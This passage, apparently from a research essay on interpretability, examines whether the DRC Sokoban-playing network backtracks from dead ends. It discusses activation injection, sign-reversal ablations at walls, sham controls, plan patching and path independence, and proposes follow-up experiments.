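A pulse tests whether the network carries out a retraction after the signal has gone, while a clamp tests what happens if the signal persists. A clamp is closer to a real wall in the DRC, because every layer receives the encoded view of the board again at every tick. The effects of a pulse may be brief. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped steering the DRC towards an inferior plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. In one nearly empty level, they steered a box for four steps, after which the agent abandoned that route for a shorter one. The experimenter should therefore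 record the plan at every tick, including the order in which squares weaken and when square 10, the start of the right passage, becomes active.

### Sham conditions

Decoded plans sometimes disappear without any edit. Bush and colleagues found that the DRC still planned routes for the boxes in levels with no agent on the board, but in some cases the whole plan vanished many steps later. They have no explanation for this. An injection experiment therefore needs an unedited run of the same length as a control, along with sham runs that repeat parts of the intervention without its supposed meaning.

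One sham writes the same vector at an open square on neither route. This square should be about as far from the fork as square 9, so that a general disturbance would reach the fork at about the same time. If the plan still changes, the effect did not depend on the signal being on the path.

In another sham, the experimenter writes a random vector of the same norm (length) at square 9, at the same tick and for the same duration. This tests whether any disturbance of that size would break the plan. The experimenter should try many random vectors and report the result for each, since Bush and colleagues' results suggest that some have large effects and others almost none.

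The experimenter should also write the real vector at square 9 before any plan exists, when the network has nothing to retract. If the network still avoids the left passage, the vector can block new plans. In that case, the final route would be the same whether the network had withdrawn a plan or never formed it, and only the readings at each tick could distinguish the two.

### The Agent-Shortcut and Box-Shortcut experiments

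Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent can reach the same result by a short or a long route. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, and the agent can walk there by either route. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to make eight versions of each, for 200 per type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

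At every game step, the researchers added the vector for the probe's NEVER label at the squares of the short route. This label means that the agent will not step onto the square again or, for box routes, that no box will leave it again. They also added the vector for the direction of the long route at its first square, until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the average success rate and standard deviation for five trained probes and for five random ones with vectors of similar norm.

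| Layer | Agent routes, trained | Agent routes, random | Box routes, trained | Box routes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (± 0.0) | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% (± 2.4) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The trained vectors worked better on average than the random ones in every layer, and far more consistently. But for agent routes in layer 3, the random vectors' five success rates had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have sent the agent the long way in more than about two thirds of levels. One possible reason is that almost any strong disturbance along the whole short route can spoil the plan there, leaving only the long route intact. An experiment that used a single random vector as its control could easily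 have produced a baseline that was misleadingly high or low.

These results are good evidence that the representations control which plan the DRC forms. They don't show the DRC retracting a plan, partly because of the timing. The edits began at the first game step, before the network had settled on a route, and continued throughout the episode. Bush and colleagues compare the plans after four steps with and without the intervention. The plans differ, but they come from separate runs, and neither run shows the network retracting a plan along the short route.

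The edits also replaced most of the computation that a backtracking network would have to do itself. Because NEVER vectors covered the short route, the network did not have to spread a signal from a dead end back to the fork. It also did not have to resume the search on its own, since the direction vector pointed to the alternative.

A further problem with treating NEVER as a dead-end signal is that a square gets this label whenever the agent's future moves don't involve it, which on most boards is true of many open squares. The label means that the agent has no plan to use the square, not that such a plan failed. In the three-variable model, adding NEVER along the short route is therefore closer to setting the path p than to setting the flag c.

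Bush and colleagues also varied the two parts separately. They ran a version with NEVER vectors and no direction vector, which removes the hint about where to go, though the edits still begin before there is a plan. With direction vectors alone, success fell much further for agent routes than for box routes, though it fell for both. They suggest that the DRC plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares labelled NEVER, whereas its box routes depend more on extending an existing direction. An injection experiment might therefore give different results for the two kinds of plan.

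A small change would bring the Shortcut experiments closer to a test of retraction. The experimenter would let the short plan form, then add the NEVER vector for one tick, only at the plan's far end, and leave out the direction vector. If the rest of the short plan then disappeared, the network itself would have spread the change. This would still test the network's response to a gap in the plan, and would not show that the network produces such a gap at real dead ends.

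### Walls that appear or disappear during play

The same paper has examples in which a dead end does appear after the plan has formed, but as a change to the board that the network observes. After the first game step in five levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall across the route the DRC had planned for a box. In all five, the decoded plan changed to a route around the wall. In five other levels, they removed a wall during play, which opened a shorter route. The plan switched to the shorter route in three levels and didn't change in two. Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand as illustrations, so the counts shouldn't be read as success rates.

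The added walls show that the DRC gives up a plan it already has when its route closes, which the Shortcut experiments do not show. They also activate the network's own obstacle detection at its natural strength. But a new wall changes the input to every layer at every tick from then on. The network may mark the old route as failed and retract it, or it may compute a new plan from the new board. The published readings come from the last tick of each game step, three ticks apart, which is too coarse to rule out the second explanation.

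A plan can change without any dead end. When walls were removed, the old route stayed open in all five levels, but the network still replaced it in three. A replaced plan is therefore weak evidence of a dead-end signal, even when the change follows an event on the board. Bush and colleagues suggest that the DRC may represent some routes as complete and needing no further search, which would explain why the other two plans didn't change. If so, an injected signal might have less effect on a complete route than on one the network is still extending, and an experimenter should test both.

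Writing a signal into the activations leaves the board unchanged, so if the plan then retreats from an open passage, new input can't be the reason. But the written activity may be incomplete or unlike anything the network normally produces. An experimenter could combine the two methods by making a wall appear at square 9 in one run, copying the resulting activity at that square into a second run without the wall, and comparing the plans tick by tick. A close match would mean that the copied activity accounts for much of the wall's effect. If only the visible wall made the plan retreat, the copied activity would be at most part of the cause.

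### The missing experiment on the DRC

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 did not find a study that wrote a dead-end signal into an open path in a maze, graph or Sokoban network, though it found work on related questions. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes inserting precomputed hidden states into a recurrent network that navigates. The researchers randomise the dimensions that seem unimportant for navigation in one condition and those that seem critical in another, then measure the agent's trajectory and how quickly it converges. This comparison is a useful form of sham control, but the measurements concern efficient navigation, not whether the network abandons a failed route.

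*Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) deals with dead ends more directly, using a maze model that writes out a route one move at a time. Its training data include routes that cross a wall and are followed immediately by an "abort" token. This training reduced the share of single attempts that crossed a wall from 22.5% to 9.4%, with aborted attempts replacing some of the failures. An outside program started a new attempt after each abort, and 13.7% of the routes it returned crossed a wall. The abort token is thus a learned dead-end signal in the output, but it leads to a restart rather than backtracking. These figures also don't show what would happen if someone inserted the internal activity behind the token while the model was on an open path. Steering vectors that make a language model write "Wait" raise a similar question about written reasoning.

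Taufeeque and colleagues identified path channels and negative wall values in the DRC that make an injection experiment possible. The proposed experiment would use two levels with a fork, one where the shorter passage is open and one where it ends in a wall. The experimenter would hold the view fixed, record the path channels' values at the wall in the blocked level, and copy them to the same square in the open level once the plan reached that square.

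The edit should include every box-movement channel for the relevant direction. The DRC has between three and six of these per direction, and any left unedited could restore the plan. A second version could edit only the long-term channels, which represent moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Winner-takes-all competition in the DRC operates among the short-term channels, so this version would not directly change any of the competing channels. It would not rule out an effect of competition, because activity passes from the long-term channels to the short-term ones.

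Timing matters more in the DRC than in the model. Because the network builds routes from both ends, a signal written in the middle of a finished route might erode it in both directions. The result would be easier to compare with the model if the experimenter wrote the signal at the tip of the part growing from the box, before that part met the one growing from the target.

The first run would apply the copied values for one tick. If the network backtracks, the squares of the short passage should weaken in order, from the edited square towards the fork. The trunk should stay active, and the longer passage should start to fill in from its first square. If the network restarted instead, the trunk would clear too. If the two passages were competing, the longer one would have to be active at the fork before the edit. If the network were settling gradually, the short passage would recover.

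A return to the short route would not by itself count against backtracking in the weak sense, because the DRC re-encodes the open board after the pulse, which could restore that route. The evidence would have to come from the few ticks between the pulse and the recovery. The network would have gone through the steps of a backtrack if, during those ticks, the trunk stayed active while the unedited squares of the short passage disappeared in order, and the longer passage began to grow only afterwards.

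The second run would clamp the same values for 15 ticks, the length of the five "thinking steps" that Bush and colleagues used. This gives a slow process time to finish and imitates a wall that is always there. But it also keeps the short route broken for the whole period, and almost any planning process might eventually favour the intact route. A lasting switch under the clamp would therefore be weaker evidence about the mechanism than the order of events in the first few ticks.

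A further control for both runs would be to write 0, as if no plan passed through the square, instead of the negative value from a real wall. In the illustration above, this is a dose of 0.6. If 0 caused the same withdrawal as −0.4, the network might be responding to a break in the route rather than to a signal that marks it as blocked. If the network soon filled the gap left by 0, but −0.4 made the plan withdraw from the neighbouring squares towards the fork, the negative value would have an effect that a gap alone does not.

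## Suppressing a dead-end signal the network has detected

Taufeeque and colleagues have tried a version of suppressing a dead-end signal in the DRC. They found where the network produces negative values at walls, reversed the sign of those values, and checked whether the network still withdrew a failing plan. They chose this intervention after reading the mechanism from the network's weights. No one has yet tried the opposite experiment of writing a false dead-end signal into the DRC.

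### How a wall erases a path

A convolution computes a square's new value from the old values around it, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. The DRC's recurrent kernels cover three by three squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the kernels between path channels extend plans. If the channel for rightward box moves has a high value at some square, the forward kernel raises the channel's value at the next square to the right, where a box pushed from there would land. The backward kernel raises the value at the square to the left, which the box could have come from. Other kernels let a route turn a corner by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are much smaller, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

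The same connections also carry negative values. With a weight of 0.8, for example, a value of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the neighbouring square, and a value of −0.5 subtracts 0.4. If the end of a route turns negative, the backward kernel lowers the squares before it one by one towards the start. If the start turns negative, the forward kernel lowers the squares towards the end.

The negative values at walls come from the output gate, a number o that the network computes for each channel at every square. If m is the cell state at that square, the hidden state is

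h = o · tanh(m)

The DRC builds on the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. In a standard LSTM, the output gate lies between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink a value. The DRC's gate lies between −1 and 1, so it can also reverse the sign. Taufeeque and colleagues found that in L2H9, a channel for rightward box moves, the gate becomes strongly negative on wall squares. Suppose the extension kernels push tanh(m) to 0.5. If the gate o is 0.8 on an open square, h is 0.4 and the route grows. If o is −0.8 on a wall square, h is −0.4 and the route starts to shrink.

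The formula suggests that a wall's negative value depends partly on a plan reaching it, because tanh(m) might stay near zero without the plan's contribution. A dead-end signal needs this property because it has to mark the path as blocked, not just the square as a wall. An experimenter could test for it by comparing the value at the same wall square in runs where a plan reaches the wall and runs where none does.

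In the three-variable model, the value at the wall square would correspond to the flag c, and the values along the route to the path p. Nothing in this mechanism corresponds to K, the set of rejected branches, so it could at most be backtracking in the weak sense.

### A level with three decision points

Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the mechanism on a level of 20 by 20 squares, four times the area of the network's training levels. They label three squares D1, D2 and D3. The dead end lies on the part of the route that grows backward from the target. This part traces the box's moves in reverse, so where it grows upward, the box would later move down.

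At D1, the backward search can continue upward in the box-down channels or turn left in the box-right channels. The straight continuation receives much more activation, and winner-takes-all competition suppresses the turn. The search runs up to D2, where it hits a wall. It then switches to the box-right channel L2H9 and continues until it hits another wall at D3. There the output gate makes L2H9 negative. The negative values spread back from D3 towards D2, and the box-down activation at D1 weakens. The box-right branch at D1 then becomes active, and the search follows it until it meets the part of the route that started at the box.

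This sequence closely matches the definition of an internal backtrack. The negative value at D3 is the candidate dead-end signal, the fading of the stretch behind it is the retraction, D1 is the branch point, and the growth of the other branch is the resumption. The search also hits a wall at D2 but turns without retracting, so a wall alone does not trigger a retraction. Likewise, the model's flag is 1 only when no onward square is open. The network might avoid retracting at D2 because the wall there produces a weaker negative value, or because the new stretch supplies enough positive activation to outweigh it.

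The least certain step is the corner at D2, where the signal has to pass from the box-right channel to the box-down channel. Taufeeque and colleagues trace the negative values along the box-right channel from D3 towards D2, then report that the box-down activation at D1 weakens. The turn kernels could carry the signal between the channels, but their weights are small. An experimenter could block only the turn kernels' connections at D2 and see whether the activation at D1 still weakens.

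The published readings also skip the ticks in which the plan changed. In the slides for Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the captions place the collision at D3 at game step 5, tick 1, and the corrected plan 12 ticks later, at step 9, tick 1. Readings from the ticks in between would show whether the squares faded in order from D3 and whether the stretch from the target to D1 stayed active. If that stretch vanished and grew back, the network restarted part of its search.

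### Reversing the sign at the wall

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the negative values cause the retraction by replacing the activations at the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, so that −0.4, for example, would become 0.4. The plan no longer retracted. At the tick when the unedited network had found the correct route, the edited network's plan ran straight through the wall to join the two parts of the route. They conclude that negative activation at obstacles is the "key driver for backtracking".

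The result is stronger evidence than the readings alone because it shows that the later plan depends on the values at a few wall squares. The switch would still have happened under the simplest form of gradual settling, where slow evidence favours the box-right branch at D1 whatever happens at D3. It would also have happened if the branches were competing and the box-right branch was going to win anyway.

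However, the edit may have removed the network's representation of the wall as well as the dead-end signal. The slides describe its effect as making the agent "ignore the wall". In the DRC, a negative value at a wall square both keeps the plan from extending onto that square and weakens the path leading there. The sign reversal cancels both effects. A network with no backtracking mechanism might also plan straight through a wall it could no longer represent.

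A more selective edit, proposed here, could separate the two effects. It would leave the negative value at D3 in place and block only its contribution to the next update of the neighbouring path square. The wall would still stop the plan from extending, but the negative value could not start to travel back. If backtracking works as Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the path should stay stuck at the wall and the other branch at D1 should remain inactive. If the path retracted anyway, something other than the blocked connection would be causing it.

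The label on the edited run names only L2H9, one of six channels for rightward box moves. If the edit changed only that channel, the other five did not restore the retraction on this level. They might on another level, since the network could have backup detectors that take over when one signal is missing.

### The test on 512 levels

A single level could be unusual, so Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the edit on transitions from 512 levels. They used the selection rule described earlier, which picks out planned squares that lose more than half their activation next to a negative value. They then replaced the negative value with its absolute value and counted the edit as a success if the planned square's activation no longer fell.

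| Channels | Success rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% ± 5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9% ± 3.3 |

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network removes distant moves from the long-term channels mainly by backtracking, whereas negative values in the short-term channels also serve other purposes. Some are part of winner-takes-all competition, and others help prevent deadlocks, positions from which the level can no longer be solved. In those cases, reversing one neighbour's sign might not remove the cause of the fall. The researchers expect the short-term figure to rise if these cases are filtered out.

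This explanation is plausible, and the network's other behaviour gives it some support. However, the selection rule could also pick up moves that the DRC erases because the agent has already made them. These erasures occur mostly in the short-term channels, and a test during "thinking steps" would exclude them. The evidence on deadlocks is weaker. Taufeeque et al. (2024) steered a box in a new direction and obtained the intended move in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked without causing a simple deadlock. They interpreted the increase as a sign that the network resists moves into deadlocks. But three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance, would succeed at least once in about 87% of cases, so the extra attempts alone could account for the rise.

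Researchers should also fix the rule for any filter before seeing the results. If they look for reasons to exclude only the failures, the success rate will rise whether or not the explanation is correct.

If each transition counts as an independent case, the widths of the intervals imply about 195 long-term transitions and 880 short-term ones, which would make the combined success rate about 55%. The 85.1% therefore describes the smaller group, although the proposed mechanism should also be easiest to isolate there.

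### Why the success rate could be too high

Reversing the sign changes the activation by twice its magnitude, so an input that weakened the path now supports it instead of just being removed. A positive value next to a planned square raises the activation at that square through the extension kernels, regardless of why it was fading.

A small calculation shows how this could inflate the success rate. Suppose a planned square has a value of 0.5 and its next value is 0.5 − r + 0.8w, where r = 0.2 is the inhibition from a rival route and w = −0.3 is the value at the neighbouring wall.

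| Edit to the wall's value | w | Next value of the planned square |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 0.06 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0.30 |
| Absolute value | 0.3 | 0.54 |

Without an edit, the planned square's value falls by far more than half, so the transition would qualify for the test. Taking the absolute value prevents the fall, which counts as a success. When the wall's value is set to zero instead, the square still fades to 0.30 because the rival also inhibits it. In this example, the wall contributed to the fall, but removing its signal would not have prevented it.

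A useful control would add the same support where there is no wall signal, by writing a positive value of similar size beside planned squares that fade without a negative neighbour. If this also kept most of those squares from fading, the high success rate would partly reflect the strength of the extension kernels. If it rarely did, the results on the 512 levels would be better evidence that wall values caused the falls there.

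Success at an adjacent square also shows only that the edit blocked one local step of the retraction. A full internal backtrack runs from the dead end to the branch point and includes the search that follows. The network might keep the adjacent square for one step and then lose it on the next. It might also keep the whole failed branch and still find the other one, as a parallel search would. In the 20-by-20 level, the edit changed the route as well as the adjacent square, which provides some of the missing evidence, but the test on 512 levels does not measure whether the route changes.

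The test included only transitions that already had a negative neighbour, as the proposed mechanism requires. The result therefore estimates how often the edit works in cases that fit the mechanism, not how many of the network's retractions the mechanism explains. If only one in five long-term retractions followed a negative neighbour, a success rate of 85.1% would cover about 17% of them. Counting every sharp fall in the plan, with or without a negative neighbour, would show what share follow one.

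### Removing the signal without adding support

The simplest improvement would be to set the wall's value to zero. In the example used for the dose of a false signal, a path channel holds 0.6 at an open square on the route and −0.4 at a wall. Setting the wall's value to zero changes it by 0.4, while taking the absolute value changes it by 0.8. If zero also stops the retraction, then the retraction depends on the negative value, and stopping it doesn't require adding positive support. Some channels may rest slightly above or below zero when no plan is present, so the average value at open squares away from any route would be a better replacement than zero.

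Taking the absolute value would not suppress the signal in channels that represent a planned move with a negative value, because a signal that weakens the plan there is already positive. Setting the signal to the resting value works for either sign.

Activation patching replaces the value at the blocked square with one the network produces naturally at a matched open square. The experimenter would build a second level where D3 is open, run the network until the route reaches D3, and copy the value there into the blocked level. In the illustration, this changes −0.4 to 0.6, a larger change than the sign reversal makes. If the plan ran through the wall after both edits, the result of the sign reversal would be less likely to come from an unusual activation. Because patching also adds support for the path, it could not show that removing the signal alone is enough, so the test at zero is still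 needed.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that slightly changing an obstacle's shape, or moving the agent by one square, can for no obvious reason change which plan the DRC chooses. Opening D3 might therefore redirect the search before it reaches D3. The experimenter should keep only pairs of matched levels in which the plans agree at every tick until the route reaches D3.

Any of these edits would be more informative if the experimenter tracked the branch point as well as the square beside the wall. While a clamp suppresses the signal, the straight branch at D1 should remain dominant and the box-right branch should stay inactive. After the release, the negative value should return at D3, the failed stretch should fade, and the box-right branch should begin to grow, all later than in the unedited run. General damage to the network would not easily explain a backtrack that is late but otherwise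 normal. The experimenter has to release the clamp before the agent pushes the box along the faulty route, because the push would change the board.

The same clamp also needs a control level without a dead end. Walls run alongside most routes in Sokoban, so the experimenter could apply the clamp to a wall that the route passes but never hits, where the plan should not change. If the plan extends into that wall too, the clamp creates plan activity wherever it is applied, and a plan through the wall at D3 is weak evidence about backtracking. This is a real risk when clamping to the absolute value and should be less common when clamping to zero.

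### Telling retraction from competition

In the level with two equally good routes described earlier, both routes stayed active when Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections behind winner-takes-all competition. One route goes down then right, and the other goes right then down. Both are visible from the first readings, and they are the kind of simultaneous plans that the group's 2024 study looked for but did not find. In the competition, the kernels between short-term channels on average subtract each direction's activity from the others at the same square, and the gates amplify small differences until one direction remains. A slight bias in the weights towards moving down breaks the tie.

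Both routes are open, so the losing route disappears without a dead end. This shows that the DRC can drop a plan through competition alone. But on the 20-by-20 level, changing the values at a wall was enough to keep the failed branch in the plan. The results suggest two processes that an experimenter can disturb separately, but each ablation was done on a level suited to one of them. A fuller test would apply both edits to both levels. The predictions in the table below assume that the account of Taufeeque and colleagues is correct.

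| Edit | Level with a dead end at D3 | Level with two open routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Observed: failed branch withdraws and the other branch grows | Observed: one route shuts off the other |
| Suppress the negative values at walls | Observed with reversed signs: plan runs through the wall | Predicted: one route still shuts off the other |
| Cut the competition between directions | Predicted: failed branch still fades, starting at the wall | Observed: both routes stay active |
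| Both edits | Predicted: failed branch stays active | Predicted: both routes stay active |

The most informative missing test is to cut the competition between branches on the level with the dead end. If the failed branch still fades from D3 towards D1, the negative values can remove it without competition. If it stays, the removal depends at least partly on competition. The cut should come only after the search has reached D3, because an earlier cut would let both branches grow from D1 at the start, and the network could find the correct route without abandoning the other.

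Even this test would not separate the two processes completely, because the DRC seems to use competition to resume its search. The box-right branch is available at D1 from the beginning, but the stronger straight branch suppresses it. When the negative values weaken the straight branch, they also reduce this suppression. In the unedited network, the wall may therefore cause the switch through competition between the branches. The sign reversal disturbs this competition too, since any support it adds to the straight branch could help it keep suppressing the box-right branch.

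The long-term channels partly avoid the problem. L2H9 is one of them, so the edit at D3 did not directly change a competing channel, though it could still affect the competition later. For the same reason, the 85.1% is more relevant to retraction than the 48.9%.

### Erasing dead ends without trying them

Negative values can also spread from a wall in a network that never abandons a plan. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a convolutional network that learned to mark the path between two points in mazes of 9 by 9 squares. Its training rewarded good answers after any number of iterations. The network's outputs over 40 iterations on a maze of 33 by 33 squares suggest that it marks the two endpoints as positive and squares with walls on three sides as negative, then spreads both values through the corridors. At a junction, spreading appears to pause until values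 have arrived from all but one of the passages. The junction then becomes negative if all of those values are negative, and positive if one is positive.

This procedure, known as dead-end filling, erases blind passages from the end back to the junction, as a retraction would, but the network does not first plan a route through them. If an experimenter suppressed the negative values at a dead end, the blind passage might stay unmarked and the final path might be wrong, so the suppression test could succeed without backtracking. The evidence that this network fills dead ends comes from its outputs at each iteration, not from interventions. Even if the network does not follow the procedure exactly, dead-end filling is a useful example of a process that resembles backtracking.

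Dead-end filling differs from a backtrack in the order of events. In dead-end filling, negative values start at every blind end at once, including ends that no route has reached. In the DRC's 20-by-20 level, by contrast, the search built a stretch from D1 through D2 to D3 before that stretch disappeared. An experimenter could test this difference further by adding a blind passage that the DRC's search never enters. If negative values spread through the passage anyway, part of what looks like retraction in the DRC could be dead-end filling that happens to overlap with a plan.

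### Stronger recurrent weights

Taufeeque and colleagues also strengthened the recurrent connections that carry a plan. The original network fails on a 16-by-16-square level with a zigzag route. Multiplying two groups of recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve that level and similar ones of up to 25 by 25 squares. On a 40-by-40 version with D1, D2 and D3, the original network's plan fades after 10 to 15 squares. With stronger weights, the plan extends farther and the network solves the level.

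A modest increase in the weights can have a large effect over many squares. In a simplified calculation where each square passes on 80% of its activation, only about 4% remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves about 54%. The same kernels carry negative values, so the stronger weights should also help a signal from a distant wall reach the branch point.

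The success on the 40-by-40 level is weaker evidence about retraction than the edit at D3, because scaling the weights changes plan extension, competition and retraction at once. The network may have solved the level only because its plans reached farther. An experimenter could reverse the sign of the wall values in the network with stronger weights and check whether it still found the correct route.

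### Replication in other training runs

Networks that learn the same task from different random seeds can develop different mechanisms. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks, each trained with a different seed, and found the connections for winner-takes-all competition in all four. Each direction's channels reinforced themselves and inhibited the channels for other directions. This finding replicates the pattern of weights but not the experiment in which cutting the connections left two routes active.

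This replication did not include the backtracking test. The sign reversal at D3 and the results from the 512 levels both come from the main network, so they do not show how often training produces the same way of handling dead ends. Repeating the test would require finding the path channels in each of the other networks and checking how their output gates respond to walls. One of those networks might mark walls differently and still withdraw a failed path, or it might have the same competition between routes but no signal that travels back from the wall.

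## Patching in a partial plan

An experimenter can also change the plan itself by copying the state of a half-finished search into another run. The network may continue from the copied plan, withdraw only its faulty part, or ignore it and plan as it otherwise would have. Researchers have written unfinished plans into the DRC and swapped whole states between puzzles in other networks. None of the experiments below used a plan that was sound up to a known branch point and bound to fail after it, so that version remains a proposal.

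### Sound plans, doomed plans and records of rejection

At step 4 in the blocked maze, the path in the three-variable model is 1–4 and the search is about to enter the left passage. An experimenter could make three patches here. A sound partial plan adds squares 10–13, the first half of the right passage, to the path. A doomed partial plan adds squares 5–7, which lead to the wall. A record of rejection leaves the path at 1–4 and adds 5 to the set K, as if the search had already tried the left passage. The predictions below follow from the model's rule.

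| Patch at step 4 | What the model does next | Exit reached at |
|---|---|---|
| None | Enters 5, reaches the wall at step 9, retracts to 4 at step 10 | Step 19 |
| Sound plan: path 1–4, 10–13 | Adds 14 at step 5 and continues | Step 9 |
| Doomed plan: path 1–7 | Adds 8 and 9, retracts to 4 at step 7, enters 10 at step 8 | Step 16 |
| Record: path 1–4, K = {5} | Enters 10 at step 5 | Step 13 |

Patching in the dead-end plan shortens the search by three steps because the model would have tried the left passage anyway. A trained network might go right immediately and reach the exit at step 13, and then the same patch would add three steps. Total time is therefore a poor measure of backtracking. A path that first grows to the wall and then returns to square 4 is better evidence.

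Patching in the sound plan is the control for patching in the doomed one. If the network discards any plan it did not build itself, both will disappear, and the loss of the doomed plan would not be evidence that the network responds to dead ends. The sound plan should be one the network would not normally choose, such as a longer open route. Otherwise, a network that ignored the patch and planned again would end up with the same squares as one that continued from it.

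To patch in a record, the experimenter needs two states that differ only in K. The blocked maze provides such a pair. At steps 4 and 10, the path is 1–4 and the flag is 0, but K is empty at step 4 and contains 5 at step 10. If the experimenter copies K from step 10 into the open maze at step 4, the model should take the right passage and reach the exit at step 13, instead of taking the open left passage and reaching it at step 10. Inhibition left over in the left passage could have the same effect for a while, so the experimenter should also vary the waiting time, as in the test for a fading signal described earlier. In the DRC, the experimenter would first have to look for activations that could hold K, since nobody has identified any.

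### Where the plan must be written

A patched plan lasts only if the network carries the edited activations forward. The ablation described earlier shows which of the DRC's channels do this. When Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the carried-over values in all 59 path channels, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they cleared a random 37 of those channels, and by 10.5% when they cleared the 37 non-path channels. The random 37 were 63% of the path channels and produced 72% of the full effect, so the stored plan seems to be spread over many channels. A patch should therefore cover all 59. If it covered only 37, the other 22 would still hold the old plan and could restore it.

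The partial plan's values should go into the hidden state, as with an injected dead-end signal, because most information from earlier ticks passes from the old hidden state through the recurrent kernels. The forget gate controls how much of the old cell state survives, and when Taufeeque and colleagues fixed it at its average, performance fell by only 2.66%.

The experimenter must also write each move into a channel with the right time horizon. Suppose one box must move right from a square now, and another box must later move down from the same square. The DRC stores the later move in a long-term channel, while the short-term channel for right keeps the short-term channel for down inactive. Once the first box has moved, the plan to move down transfers to the short-term channel. If the experimenter writes the later move into the short-term channel too early, winner-takes-all competition might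 erase it, and the experimenter might mistake this for a retraction.

An experimenter could get a plan that will fail from two levels that match except that a passage is open in one and ends in a wall in the other. They would run the open level until the route was two squares short of the wall's position, then copy the plan into the blocked level. Copying the whole recurrent state would be the same computation as adding the wall during play, which Bush and colleagues did in five levels. The copied state would still contain the network's representation of the old board, so the network could respond to the difference between the two boards. Copying only the path channels avoids most of this problem, because the remaining channels keep the values they had in the blocked level. The experimenter would still need to check any path channels that also respond to walls.

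### Two half-finished routes in the DRC

Taufeeque and colleagues have patched partial plans into the DRC for a different purpose, to test whether the network prefers short routes or takes whichever route it completes first. They built a level where a box can reach its target by a left route of 13 squares or a right route of 7, and wrote both routes into the starting hidden state, leaving out the last squares of each.

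| Squares missing from the left route | Squares missing from the right route | Route the network kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Left (13 squares) |
| 3 | 2 | Right (7 squares) |

With two squares missing from each, both routes grew until they reached the target. The left route arrived with higher activation because of the kernels that extend a route in a straight line, and winner-takes-all competition then removed the right route. When one more square was missing from the left route, the right route won. This reversal can't be explained by how much of each route was written in, because the left route still had 10 squares in place and the right route only 5. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC favors a plan that is close to completion over a short one. It normally finds short routes because they take less time to build.

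The experiment shows that the DRC can continue from a plan that researchers have written into its state. The ablation showed only that the network depends on carried-over values. However, the patching result comes from a single level, and Taufeeque and colleagues do not report the number of trials.

It also shows that a plan can disappear after a patch without reaching a dead end. Either route would have brought the box to the target, so the route that disappeared had no faulty part to withdraw. If an experimenter had decoded only the right-hand route in the first condition, its growth and sudden disappearance could have looked like backtracking.

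A small change would turn this into a test of retraction. The experimenter would write in only the left route, with two squares missing, and put a wall on the last missing square. The right route would be open but absent from the starting state. If the DRC backtracks, the left route should grow up to the wall and then fade from that end, and the right route should start growing afterwards. But the DRC also builds routes backward from the target, so the right route might start growing before the left one fails. The experimenter would therefore need to record when the right route becomes active both next to the box and next to the target.

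### Recovery without backtracking

Suppose the network ends up with a correct plan after such a patch. This would be weak evidence of backtracking, because some networks reach the same final state wherever they start. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call this property path independence. They study networks that apply one function f repeatedly to a state z while receiving the input x at every step:

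z_{t+1} = f(x, z_t)

A network is path independent on an input if its long-run behaviour is the same for every starting state. One example is the rule z_{t+1} = (z_t + 1)/2. Starting from 0, it gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Starting from 9, it gives 5, 3 and 2. Both sequences approach 1 because each step halves the distance to 1. The rule corrects a bad start without any step that checks for an error. By contrast, z_{t+1} = z_t + 1 preserves the difference between two starting values.

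Anil and colleagues measure path independence by transplanting states. They run the network on two inputs until it settles, swap the two final states, and let it settle again on the original inputs. The asymptotic alignment score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new final states for each input, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They also search for starting states that push the network as far as possible from its usual result. The table shows their results on 13-by-13 mazes.

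| Network | Alignment score | Accuracy | Score from the worst start found | Accuracy from that start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |

The path-independent network would probably also recover from a doomed plan, since even a deliberate search found no starting state that led it to a wrong answer. But path independence does not rule out backtracking, because it describes only where the computation ends, not how it gets there. A backtracking search program that returned the only correct route from any starting path would also be path independent in its answer.

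In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) ran a similar transplant on convolutional maze solvers. After 50 iterations, they replaced a network's state with the state it had reached at the same point on a different maze. Some of the networks had "recall", meaning that they received the maze again at every iteration. The best of these solved all the test mazes after the swap, in 28.79 iterations on average, compared with 22.10 from a normal start. Networks without recall solved none, because after the swap they no longer had access to the original maze.

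The swapped state was therefore worse than no plan at all, and the network needed almost seven extra iterations. It may have used them to remove the old route, but we can't tell from the average number of iterations whether it cleared everything first, withdrew particular branches, or moved all squares gradually towards the new solution. The swap also differs from a partial plan that can't be completed, because nearly all of the inserted route belongs to another maze and a backtracking network would have no correct early section to keep.

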